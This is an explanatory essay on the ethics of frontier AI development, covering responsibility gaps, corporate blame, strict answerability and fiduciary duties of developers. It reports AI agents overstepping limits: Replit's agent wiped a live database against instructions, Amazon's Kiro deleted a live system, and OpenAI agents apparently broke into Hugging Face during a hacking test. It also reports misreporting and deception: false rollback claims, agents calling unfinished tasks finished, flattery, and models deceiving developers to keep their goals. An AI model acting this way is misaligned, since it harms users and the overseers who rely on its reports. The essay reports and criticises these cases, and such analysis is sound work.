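# The Ethics of Frontier AI Development: What Philosophers Say About the Responsibilities of Developers

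## What frontier developers decide and what it means to hold them responsible

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most generally capable of their time. Very many people use these models to write software, answer questions and carry out tasks, and a mistake in building one can also affect people who have never used it. The ethics of frontier AI development concerns what these companies and their staff owe to everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such companies in the United States and say a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

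The meaning of "frontier" keeps changing, and attempts to define it have become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at more than 10^26 basic mathematical operations in training. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the frontier by company, for instance by yearly spending on AI research. This approach also suits ethics, because several important choices, such as how to guard research secrets or watch for sabotage by insiders, do not concern any single model.

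### The choices in building a model

A developer must first decide whether to train a model, before it knows what the model will be like. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when they are hardest to detect.

Developers next choose the training data. In pretraining, as Lazar (2024) explains in *Frontier AI Ethics*, software splits a vast body of text into tokens (words or parts of words), hides some of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden ones well. The resulting model continues text fluently and reproduces any toxic content in its sources. The choice of data itself also harms or benefits people. Lazar observes that these models capture value from the creative work of millions of people and turn it into private profit.

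The developer then decides how the model should behave. It tunes the model first on examples of good answers, then on judgements of the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers, a person picks the better one, and an algorithm learns from many such picks to predict what people will prefer. The developer then trains the model to give answers that the algorithm predicts people will prefer. A variant replaces the human judge with a second model that applies a list of principles, which someone has to write. Lazar notes that Anthropic, which pioneered this method, never explicitly trained its model Claude to weigh one principle against another, so its makers had not settled how it would trade them off. The stages after pretraining once took about 1 per cent of the computing used to train a model; by 2025 industry observers put the share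 at 10 to 20 per cent.

Developers choose what to test for and how bad a result must be before they stop. SB 1047 would have made them submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Even with a plan, developers must interpret the results. Some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, but researchers disagree about whether models would behave this way outside the laboratory.

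A developer can release a model in several ways. It can offer access through an interface it controls, with filters on inputs and outputs, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after which it can no longer recall the model. The difference matters because, as Lazar reports, researchers found that a little further tuning could easily remove safety training, even from the most capable models of the time.

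After releasing a model, the developer still decides what misuse to watch for, whom to cut off and when to withdraw the model. It also has reason to keep testing. Models of the o1 type do better on many tasks when they get more computing time to work on an answer, so they may later be able to do more than they could in the laboratory.

Deployers and users make choices too. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a developer's model in a product or service, such as a clinic that builds a booking assistant on it. A user is someone who uses that product, such as a patient who types a question to the assistant. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The roles also overlap because a deployer can add software that gives the whole system abilities and risks that the model alone lacks.

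### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose a dog bites a visitor. The dog caused the wound but is not morally responsible for it, because it cannot grasp or act on moral reasons. If the owner knew the dog was aggressive and let it roam, the owner is to blame. Blame is a backward-looking responsibility because it concerns something that has already happened.

In a different version of the story, the dog had never bitten anyone, the owner had shut it in the yard, and a delivery driver left the gate open. Blaming the owner seems unfair. But the owner is still answerable, which means the visitor can properly expect the owner to come out, explain what happened and apologise, as nobody would expect of a passing stranger. Who pays the doctor is a matter of liability, and where liability is strict, the owner pays without any proof of fault. The owner also has a forward-looking responsibility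 to make sure the dog does not bite again.

Philosophers do not always use the words this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, "forward-looking" describes theories that justify praise and blame by their good effects, and "answerability" has at least three technical meanings. The plainer senses in the dog story are the useful ones for developers, because a developer can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another. A company whose model helps a stranger break into a bank's network might not be to blame and still have to repair the flaw. Whether it must also answer to the bank when it was not at fault is disputed.

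### Control and knowledge

On the classic account, a person is to blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the same encyclopedia, illustrates the awareness condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On most views, he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past the warning sign.

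A frontier developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a weapon cannot excuse itself simply by saying it did not know. Philosophers disagree about how much it must have foreseen to be blamed for the harm. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if she believed that an event of just that kind might follow, so a developer would seldom be to blame for an inventive misuse of its model. Others think it is enough that she believed someone might get hurt, and a company that has publicly warned of the dangers of its own products has already met that condition.

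Zimmerman goes further, arguing that ignorance excuses a person unless she is culpable for it, and that she is culpable only if it stems from an earlier act she knew was wrong. Blame must then always trace back to knowing wrongdoing, which may be rare. An engineer who skips a test, for example, usually thinks that skipping it is fine. Critics object that this would let people escape blame by not thinking about whether their actions are wrong. The objection is especially persuasive for AI companies, since they decide how hard to look for problems with their own models.

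Responsibility also depends on control, and developers often argue that competition leaves them no alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that an agent can be responsible without having alternatives, but that the action must come from the agent's own way of deciding, which must be responsive to reasons, including moral ones. On their account, a company under pressure still has the control that responsibility requires if its process for approving a release could have registered a good reason to hold back.

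### Whether a company can be to blame

Fischer and Ravizza had individual people in mind, and a company is not obviously the same sort of thing. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts from the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. An individualist about responsibility accepts that result, because once everyone has taken their own share, no responsibility is left to assign. A collectivist thinks the company itself can carry responsibility that none of its members carries.

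Peter French gave the classic defence of the collectivist view. A company has an internal decision structure, a set of offices and rules that determines whose decisions count and how. French argued that when staff act through this structure, their acts become the company's own, done for the company's reasons. List and Philip Pettit add an argument from voting. List's example is a court of three judges, but the same pattern applies to an imaginary release committee whose members agree that a model should be released only if it passes three tests.

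| | Evaluations passed? | Safeguards adequate? | Monitoring ready? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the release itself, it withholds the model. If it votes on each test and draws its conclusion from the majority answers, it releases a model that every member thinks should be withheld. Pettit argues that organisations have reason to use the second method because they need their decisions to be consistent with each other and with past decisions. A group that works this way can form a judgement of its own that none of its members shares.

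To be held responsible, a group must also be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on those judgements, have access to the relevant information, and control what it does. List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, though any given company may not. He suggests that the law might require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they have procedures for meeting the conditions before they get a licence to operate. For an AI developer, that might mean having an internal body that can stop a release on moral grounds.

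In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) claims that a central argument for separate corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. He also thinks collectivists misunderstand "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to things that merely behave as though they had purposes. List's definition of an agent is open to this second objection, since he allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting it. But he bases corporate *responsibility* on a further capacity for moral judgement, which a thermostat lacks.

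Another objection is that even if groups can be agents, the agent in a large company seems to be its management, because most employees never hear of the decision at issue, let alone take part in it. Blaming the company then adds nothing to blaming the managers. But this only makes the group agent smaller. The imaginary committee above could consist entirely of managers and still decide on something none of them favoured.

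The hardest doubt to dismiss about holding companies responsible is that there seems to be nothing there to be angry at, even when they seem to deserve blame. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, sees this puzzle in the public response to the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven workers and caused a vast oil spill. People furious with the oil company BP boycotted petrol stations that it had sold years before. Michael McKenna, one of the philosophers Shoemaker discusses, argues that blame is like a conversation in which only a being capable of resentment and guilt can take part. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that companies can have working equivalents of these emotions. Shoemaker proposes that there is more than one kind of responsibility, so a company may qualify for one and not another.

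Much of the practical case against a developer still holds even if McKenna is right. A company can pay compensation or change its testing without feeling guilty. BP, for example, made criminal and civil payments of more than $42 billion. Holding a company responsible also doesn't excuse the individuals involved. List holds that people may be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried out its decisions, authorised them as directors or owners, or designed the organisation that made those decisions.

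### What makes a choice wrong

Accepting that a company can be responsible leaves open what it ought to do, and the main families of moral theory differ on this question. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, so they consider a risky release right if it has a better expected balance of benefits over harms than the alternatives. Rights theorists hold that each person has claims, such as a claim not to be injured, that others may not override just because doing so would produce more benefit overall. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject, so they consider a policy from the standpoint of the person who stands to lose most from it.

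### Models that act on their own

All of these theories would apply to a model that only answered questions, but many models now do more. Lazar describes a language model agent as a system in which a model uses other software, examines the result and takes its next step towards a goal without a person supervising each step. In 2024 he judged that models could not yet plan and reason well enough to work reliably on their own where the stakes were high, though he expected highly autonomous agents before long. His assessment no longer describes the leading models, which by late 2026 carry out long tasks with little supervision.

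In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan found frontier developers trying hard to automate large parts of AI research. They imagine a model that discovers a new design, which the developer uses to train a second model, which then discovers another design. People at the company would start this process, but they might neither make nor foresee many of the choices in it. That makes it harder for them to meet both the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility, which is why some philosophers think trained models open a responsibility gap. In such a gap, it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions.

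## The view that trained models leave a gap in responsibility

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which predates today's frontier models and takes its examples from lifts, a Mars rover and a robot dog. Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer tells buyers what the machine will do, in a manual or through common understanding, and so hands control to the operator. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

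Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had by then changed its settings in response to that traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay.

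The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither control nor predict its particular actions.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So when one of those actions causes harm, no one is responsible.

Matthias leaves the third premise unspoken. He attributes the mistake to the machine but does not discuss blaming it.

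Most of his paper defends the second premise by describing how programmers lost control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every line, so she is responsible for any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as statements, so its trainer can only check it by running test cases. If the system also learns by trial and error while in use, mistakes are unavoidable because it improves partly by making them. A software agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

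Matthias does not think society will give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do jobs such as traffic control. He wants morality and law to find a new way to deal with the harm. But he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and his argument is much weaker for liability, which can be strict and so require neither control nor foresight. Any gap that learning machines leave is therefore mainly in blame. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812.

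### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws a more drastic conclusion from similar premises. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers did not foresee. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

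The commanding officer seems a better candidate. She accepted a risk when she sent the weapon into battle, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that holding her responsible may be right for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, she would take the blame for a decision she did not make.

The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding it responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishing it would require it to be able to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He believes no machine will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

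Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for an occasional accident, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

Sparrow's concession about artillery matters for frontier AI because most of the case for a responsibility gap around trained models rests on their unpredictability. He thinks unpredictability alone may well leave responsibility with the person who put the weapon to use. He sees a gap only when a machine acts on ends of its own, and he does not claim to explain fully what makes ends a machine's own.

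### From lifts to general-purpose models

Frontier developers have more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer in one respect, because they usually fix a model's weights before release and can test the same model their customers will use. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning after they are sold.

In other respects they have less. A lift does one thing, but no manual could list the correct operations of a general-purpose model, so the developer cannot hand over control in the way Matthias describes. The developer chose the training data and the feedback but not the model's answers. Deployers and users decide what the model is used for, and they know even less than the developer about how it will behave.

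In 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent on a platform run by the company Replit. On the ninth day, as Medsker and Virmani recount, the agent wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then falsely told him that he could not roll back the change. Lemkin had told the agent not to touch live data, Replit had not intended the deletion, and whoever trained the underlying model had presumably never heard of the database.

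Medsker and Virmani deny that this leaves nobody responsible. They argue that what looks like a machine's decision always results from objectives and permissions that people chose. After the incident, Replit announced an automatic separation between development work and live data, which Medsker and Virmani think it should have had from the start. This is a good reply to the second premise, because Replit could not have predicted that particular deletion but did control whether the agent could reach the database. The reply is less convincing where no such barrier is available. For example, nobody knows how to build a chatbot that can give useful medical answers but cannot give bad ones.

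### Many hands

A gap in responsibility can also arise when no learning machine is involved. In 1980 Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one person seems responsible for the result. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster is an example.

The two problems have different causes. A programmer working alone may be unable to predict what a system she trained will do, and a thousand engineers may together cause a disaster with software they can read line by line. Frontier AI tends to have both problems. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give the example of a car with an automated driving system. A crash might involve the driver, the carmaker, the firms that supplied the software, other drivers whose data the system learned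 from, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences, and each of them might have a fair excuse.

When many people contribute to a failure, one of them can also become a scapegoat. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, and it had not extended that rule to the agent. Medsker and Virmani see this as an example of what M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

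Some philosophers doubt that learning machines add a separate problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap from AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. The lone programmer seems to count against this, since she works alone and does not belong to a group. Still, if List is right that a company can carry responsibility that none of its members carries, much of the gap inside a company closes. The gap remains for harms to which a developer, a deployer and a user each contributed, because the three have no shared decision procedure and so do not form an agent together.

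### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate treats at least four problems as one. One is the culpability gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, in which a harm occurs and nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their actions to each other, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell her patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. If a welfare agency automates its decisions, for example, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that may refuse to disclose how the system works. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out.

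Frontier models threaten all four forms of responsibility, though to different degrees. Matthias described the threat to culpability, and the problem of many hands makes it worse. Moral accountability is harder to achieve because a developer often cannot explain why its model gave a particular answer. But the developer can explain why it chose its tests and release date, and an injured person may care more about those reasons. If a developer keeps them to itself, the obstacle to accountability is secrecy, which it could end at any time.

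The models put public accountability at risk only where public bodies use them. In those cases, a single developer's model may affect decisions in many agencies at once, with no official able to explain the model.

The active gap differs from the others because the responsibility still exists and people are failing to meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely but wrongly believes that it is not her job to reduce the harm her products do. If she could have known better, she is at fault, so some apparent gaps in culpability are ordinary failures of duty.

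### Whether the model itself could be to blame

Most philosophers accept the third premise, at least for present models. Sparrow's reason was that machines cannot suffer. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) gives a different reason for language models. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard it as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. We can read the temperature from a thermometer, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and a wrong reading is a fault in the device rather than a mistake it has made.

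Keshet thinks the output of a language model is like that reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but random variation does not amount to choice. He applies this view to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since the same process generates the reasoning.

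The argument's weak point is that it infers what a model lacks from how the model works. A cell-by-cell description of a human brain would not mention commitments either. Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by the role it plays, will ask what role a commitment plays that nothing in the model does. Keshet denies that playing the right role would be enough, and this disagreement is much older than language models.

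Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, challenges the claim that a harmful robot would leave nobody to punish. Björnsson and Hess's defence of blaming companies also raises a problem for the usual view, because it rests on companies having working equivalents of guilt and resentment. Anyone who accepts that defence cannot rule out blaming models just because they have no feelings, and would have to show that models lack these equivalents too.

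Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems, but this does not follow from his argument. If the model is not to blame, a human may be, but it is also possible that nobody is, as Matthias fears.

### Whether the gap matters

Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and few people think this raises a philosophical problem. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. It is not obvious why we should be more alarmed when a self-steering rover falls into the same hole. The best answer is probably Sparrow's, that a rare accident differs from a technology that regularly leaves nobody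 to blame.

Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, start from the comparison with bridges. They accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is culpable, and find this tolerable if society reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and sets the permitted rate of failure as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about whether anyone can set such a standard for a system that behaves unpredictably and that several firms shape. The objection is especially strong for frontier models, because they have no fixed purpose to test against. Yet people could write such a standard, and a developer that releases a model without one might be at fault for that.

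Unlike Medsker and Virmani, Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism and Responsibility for AI*, accepts that the gap exists and rejects only what Matthias and Sparrow infer from it. Demirtas holds that older technologies raise the same concern and that the gap is no reason for moral worry about developing or using AI. In Demirtas's view, someone might still justly be punished, have to give an account or owe reparations.

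Whether this is reassuring depends on what we lose when nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that developers will have less reason to be careful, that victims will be less likely to get compensation, and that people will have no proper target for their anger. A duty to make reparations deals with compensation and partly restores the incentive to be careful, but it does little about the anger. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that a key unresolved question in this debate is the old one of how much emotions such as resentment matter to responsibility.

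Someone who thinks they matter less can reject the first premise, at least as a claim about every kind of responsibility. Matthias himself says that holding a person responsible may just mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. A developer can do that even for a harm it did not foresee. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends a duty to answer that does not depend on fault.

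### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias's argument is most vulnerable in its second premise, which concerns *particular* actions. He considers the reply that makers can at least predict how often their machines will fail. A manufacturer might know, for instance, that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Matthias dismisses such figures because they do not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But blame rarely requires foresight of the particular event. We can blame a drunk driver for hitting someone even though he did not know whom he would hit, or where. Even Zimmerman's demanding condition for blame concerns only the *kind* of event the person believed might follow.

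In one of Matthias's own examples, the makers have this sort of foresight. Their program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. They designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, knowing that it would tell some healthy people they were ill. Matthias still excuses them, arguing that they made the less dangerous mistake the more likely one and that society had accepted the technology for its benefits. These are reasons for thinking the risk was worth taking, and they don't depend on the makers' ignorance.

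A developer that knows its model sometimes invents facts or deletes files likewise cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not foresee a particular deletion. It has to show that it was right to take the risk. It cannot easily appeal, as Matthias does, to a decision by society as a whole, because the companies themselves decide when to release their models. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction. In *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (The Irish Times, 2023), he says that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

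Everyone in this debate has difficulty deciding how broadly to describe a kind of harm. Almost any inventor can foresee that something bad might happen, but hardly any could foresee that an agent would wipe one customer's database on the ninth day of a trial. A sensible test is whether the developer foresaw enough to know what precautions to take. A company that expects its agents to do something destructive now and then can restrict their permissions without knowing which files are in danger.

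A developer's excuse that it did not foresee a harm is strongest when nobody had thought of that kind of harm. Porter (2021) observes that unforeseen harms make gap arguments credible, and models that people can put to almost any use are likely to cause some. A developer that skipped the relevant tests loses the excuse. It is harder to judge a developer that tested carefully, still did not understand its model well, and released it expecting surprises. Whether that developer is to blame for a harm it never imagined depends on whether Zimmerman is right about how much a person must have foreseen to be blameworthy.

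## The view that developers must answer for their models even without fault

Kiener thinks a developer that tested carefully and still released a harmful model owes the people harmed an answer, whether or not it is to blame. Answering, in his sense, means giving the reasons that seemed to justify what one did. An engineer answers for a driverless car's crash when she says why she thought it right to put the car on the road with the setting that made it speed up. If she explains only that the setting made it speed up, she has given a report, which an outside expert could also give.

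On this view, which he calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

The view is strict because neither condition requires fault. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over and kills a child. He caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. The child's parents may therefore ask him to account for himself, and he must do so. He may need to say only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know he was careful.

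### Why a careful person owes an answer

The argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that if you have a reason to do something and fail to do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, parents who don't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

The lorry driver did not neglect his duty, so Kiener has to extend the idea. He points to the mismatch between the purpose of the driver's precautions, keeping pedestrians safe, and what happened. To find the next best thing, he asks what the driver must not do. A driver who called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him would disrespect the parents, which would harm them further. The driver avoids this by explaining himself and acknowledging his part. Kiener offers strict answerability as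 the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

This extension is open to challenge. If the driver's duty was only to drive carefully, he fulfilled it, and no reason remains for him to act on. Shrugging off the death might also show a terrible character without the parents having a right to an explanation. The best reply is probably that drivers owe care to pedestrians for the pedestrians' sake, so it would be odd if a driver owed nothing to the family of one he killed.

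Shoemaker denies that the careful driver is answerable for the harm she causes. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, so that on looking back she either stands by her reasons or finds something to change in how she decides. The careful driver has nothing to change. Shoemaker adds that nobody can respond to the reasons against a harm she could not have foreseen. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the driver could respond to those reasons earlier, by taking precautions. Someone who has her brakes checked is already responding to the reasons against running people over. This reply suits AI developers even better than drivers, since a developer can take precautions throughout training and testing.

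### Entanglement and vulnerability

Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the duties of a role. A parent may feel bound to apologise for a window her child broke, even though she did nothing wrong, because the child is hers. Goetze calls this tie moral entanglement and argues that computing professionals have it with the systems they design, so they ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems do even when they are not to blame. The tie explains why we look first to the makers of a model and not to everyone who had some duty of care. It is less clear how strong it is for one of a thousand engineers, who may feel that the model is hardly hers.

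Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant doubt that a lack of control and knowledge is the real problem with AI, because people often lack both in their own actions. We hold each other responsible anyway, partly because doing so helps us become better agents. This works because we are vulnerable to how others respond. People are vulnerable to AI systems in many ways, but the systems are not vulnerable to them, and Vallor and Vierkant think this imbalance is the gap that deserves attention. If they are right, a developer cannot close the gap merely by issuing a statement, because the people harmed need some way of affecting the company in return.

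### Too many people to ask

More than one person usually meets Kiener's two conditions when an AI system causes harm. He imagines Carol, who designs the software of a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole crash. Kiener follows Zimmerman in denying that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it.

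Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives also work on a real car, and each has duties that come with the job. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, and it may be right to question others before her, but she is still answerable. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

This abundance creates a dilemma. Victims cannot in practice question everyone who contributed, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener and David Enoch had already argued that a person can make herself responsible by declaring that she is. Critics objected that a declaration cannot create responsibility where there was none. But if she was already answerable, her declaration only has to give others permission to question her first, so they do her no injustice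 by doing so.

The company that built a frontier model is the obvious one to volunteer to answer for it, because it can speak for its staff and holds most of the records. But the company may prefer to keep quiet and hope that victims approach the deployer instead, and Kiener's solution does not cover what victims should do in that case.

### Whether an answer is enough

Those who hold that harm from AI leaves a responsibility gap may object that strict answerability is not real responsibility, or that it is real responsibility but still leaves no one to blame.

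Kiener replies that a lack of responsibility matters only where responsibility is needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and this troubles no one. If people could reliably and fairly demand answers from those who build and use AI, he thinks it is unclear what blame would add. He would still allow blame when questioning reveals a fault, but he rejects the assumption that we need someone to blame before we have asked any questions, and he challenges defenders of the responsibility gap to explain why we do.

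A grieving family may want more than an explanation, and a large company can produce explanations easily. The lorry driver would find it very hard to say "We did our best" to the parents' faces, but a communications department can write it with almost no effort. The reply to this objection is much stronger if outsiders can check the answer. A developer that must give its reasons while others examine its records risks exposing its own negligence, so it has more at stake than a company that only apologises. Kiener argues that victims may demand an answer, but somebody else has to provide the means of checking it.

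### What an answerable developer owes beforehand

A developer that releases a dangerous model but happens to harm nobody does not meet Kiener's first condition. It may still have failed in its duties, because those duties apply before any harm occurs. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff holds that a person's duties also determine what they must answer for later, and Baum and colleagues apply this principle to AI agents.

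Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The leader could not have approved every message without losing the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues therefore ask whether she gave the agent adequate instructions and limits for someone in her position, and whether she reviewed its work and revised those instructions and limits, rather than whether she controlled the message that did the damage. They argue that this is her duty. She may be to blame if she did it badly, but if she did it well and harm followed anyway, she is answerable without being to blame.

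The company that supplies the agent must answer when the agent fails to follow sound instructions. Both parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues also hold that people should not yet deploy an agent in a high-risk use if nobody can properly oversee it there. This rule is demanding for developers who sell agents on the promise that customers need not watch them. In one live test that Baum and colleagues cite, agents reported unfinished tasks as finished.

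Duff's principle also limits what a developer must answer for. A company can object that its role did not require it to prevent a particular harm, and someone then has to decide how broadly to describe its duties. The same difficulty arises in deciding how much a person must foresee to be blamed, but it is milder with duties, because a duty to protect outsiders during a dangerous test can cover damage that nobody imagined.

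### Duties to people who rely on an assistant

Developers may owe more to people who depend on them. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company running an AI assistant has fiduciary duties to its long-term users, like those a trustee has to the person whose money she manages. The company has wide discretion over matters important to the user, who relies on it and cannot protect herself against its choices. Employers have similar discretion over their staff without being fiduciaries, so Lange also requires the company to have undertaken to act in the user's interest. He thinks it does so by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned, even if the terms of service deny this commitment.

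The duty of loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests ahead of the user's. A trustee who invests the fund in a business she profits from has breached this duty even if the investment does well. Lange holds that a developer is likewise at fault if it lets its interest in keeping people chatting shape how it trains the assistant, even if no user is worse off. On this view, it must remove the conflict of interest or, if it cannot, keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If that fails too, it must stop the activity.

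The duty of care requires a developer to find out what its assistant is doing to people. A user reading one conversation at a time may not notice her beliefs drifting over several months, but the developer can see such patterns across many users. A developer that could look for them and doesn't has breached its duty, whatever it would have found. A developer also may not choose a design that keeps it ignorant and then use privacy as an excuse. This answers the worry that a company could escape blame by never looking for problems.

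Lange's other two duties, candour and good faith, apply especially to changes in the assistant. When the makers of the companion app Replika changed its behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in its online community rose about fivefold. Candour would have required the makers to tell users about the change and explain it. Good faith also forbids a developer to redesign an assistant to fit the developer's own idea of what is good for users, even if it does so openly and to its own disadvantage, unless the users have authorised this. These two duties can conflict. Lange says that an assistant that flatters people breaches candour, but also that a developer may breach good faith by making its assistant disagree with people more often for their own good.

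Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They argued that the companies' interests inherently conflict with their users', that nobody could enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his claim to assistants that people come to rely on and by offering it alongside regulation. The conflict remains, however, because a company's managers also have duties to shareholders, who may profit from the engagement that harms users. Lange accepts that with current methods it is hard to separate engagement from what the assistant is trained to achieve, so his rule may require some companies to give up a profitable way of training their products.

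### The break-in at Hugging Face

Fiduciary duties to users would not have protected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from the attack it suffered on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

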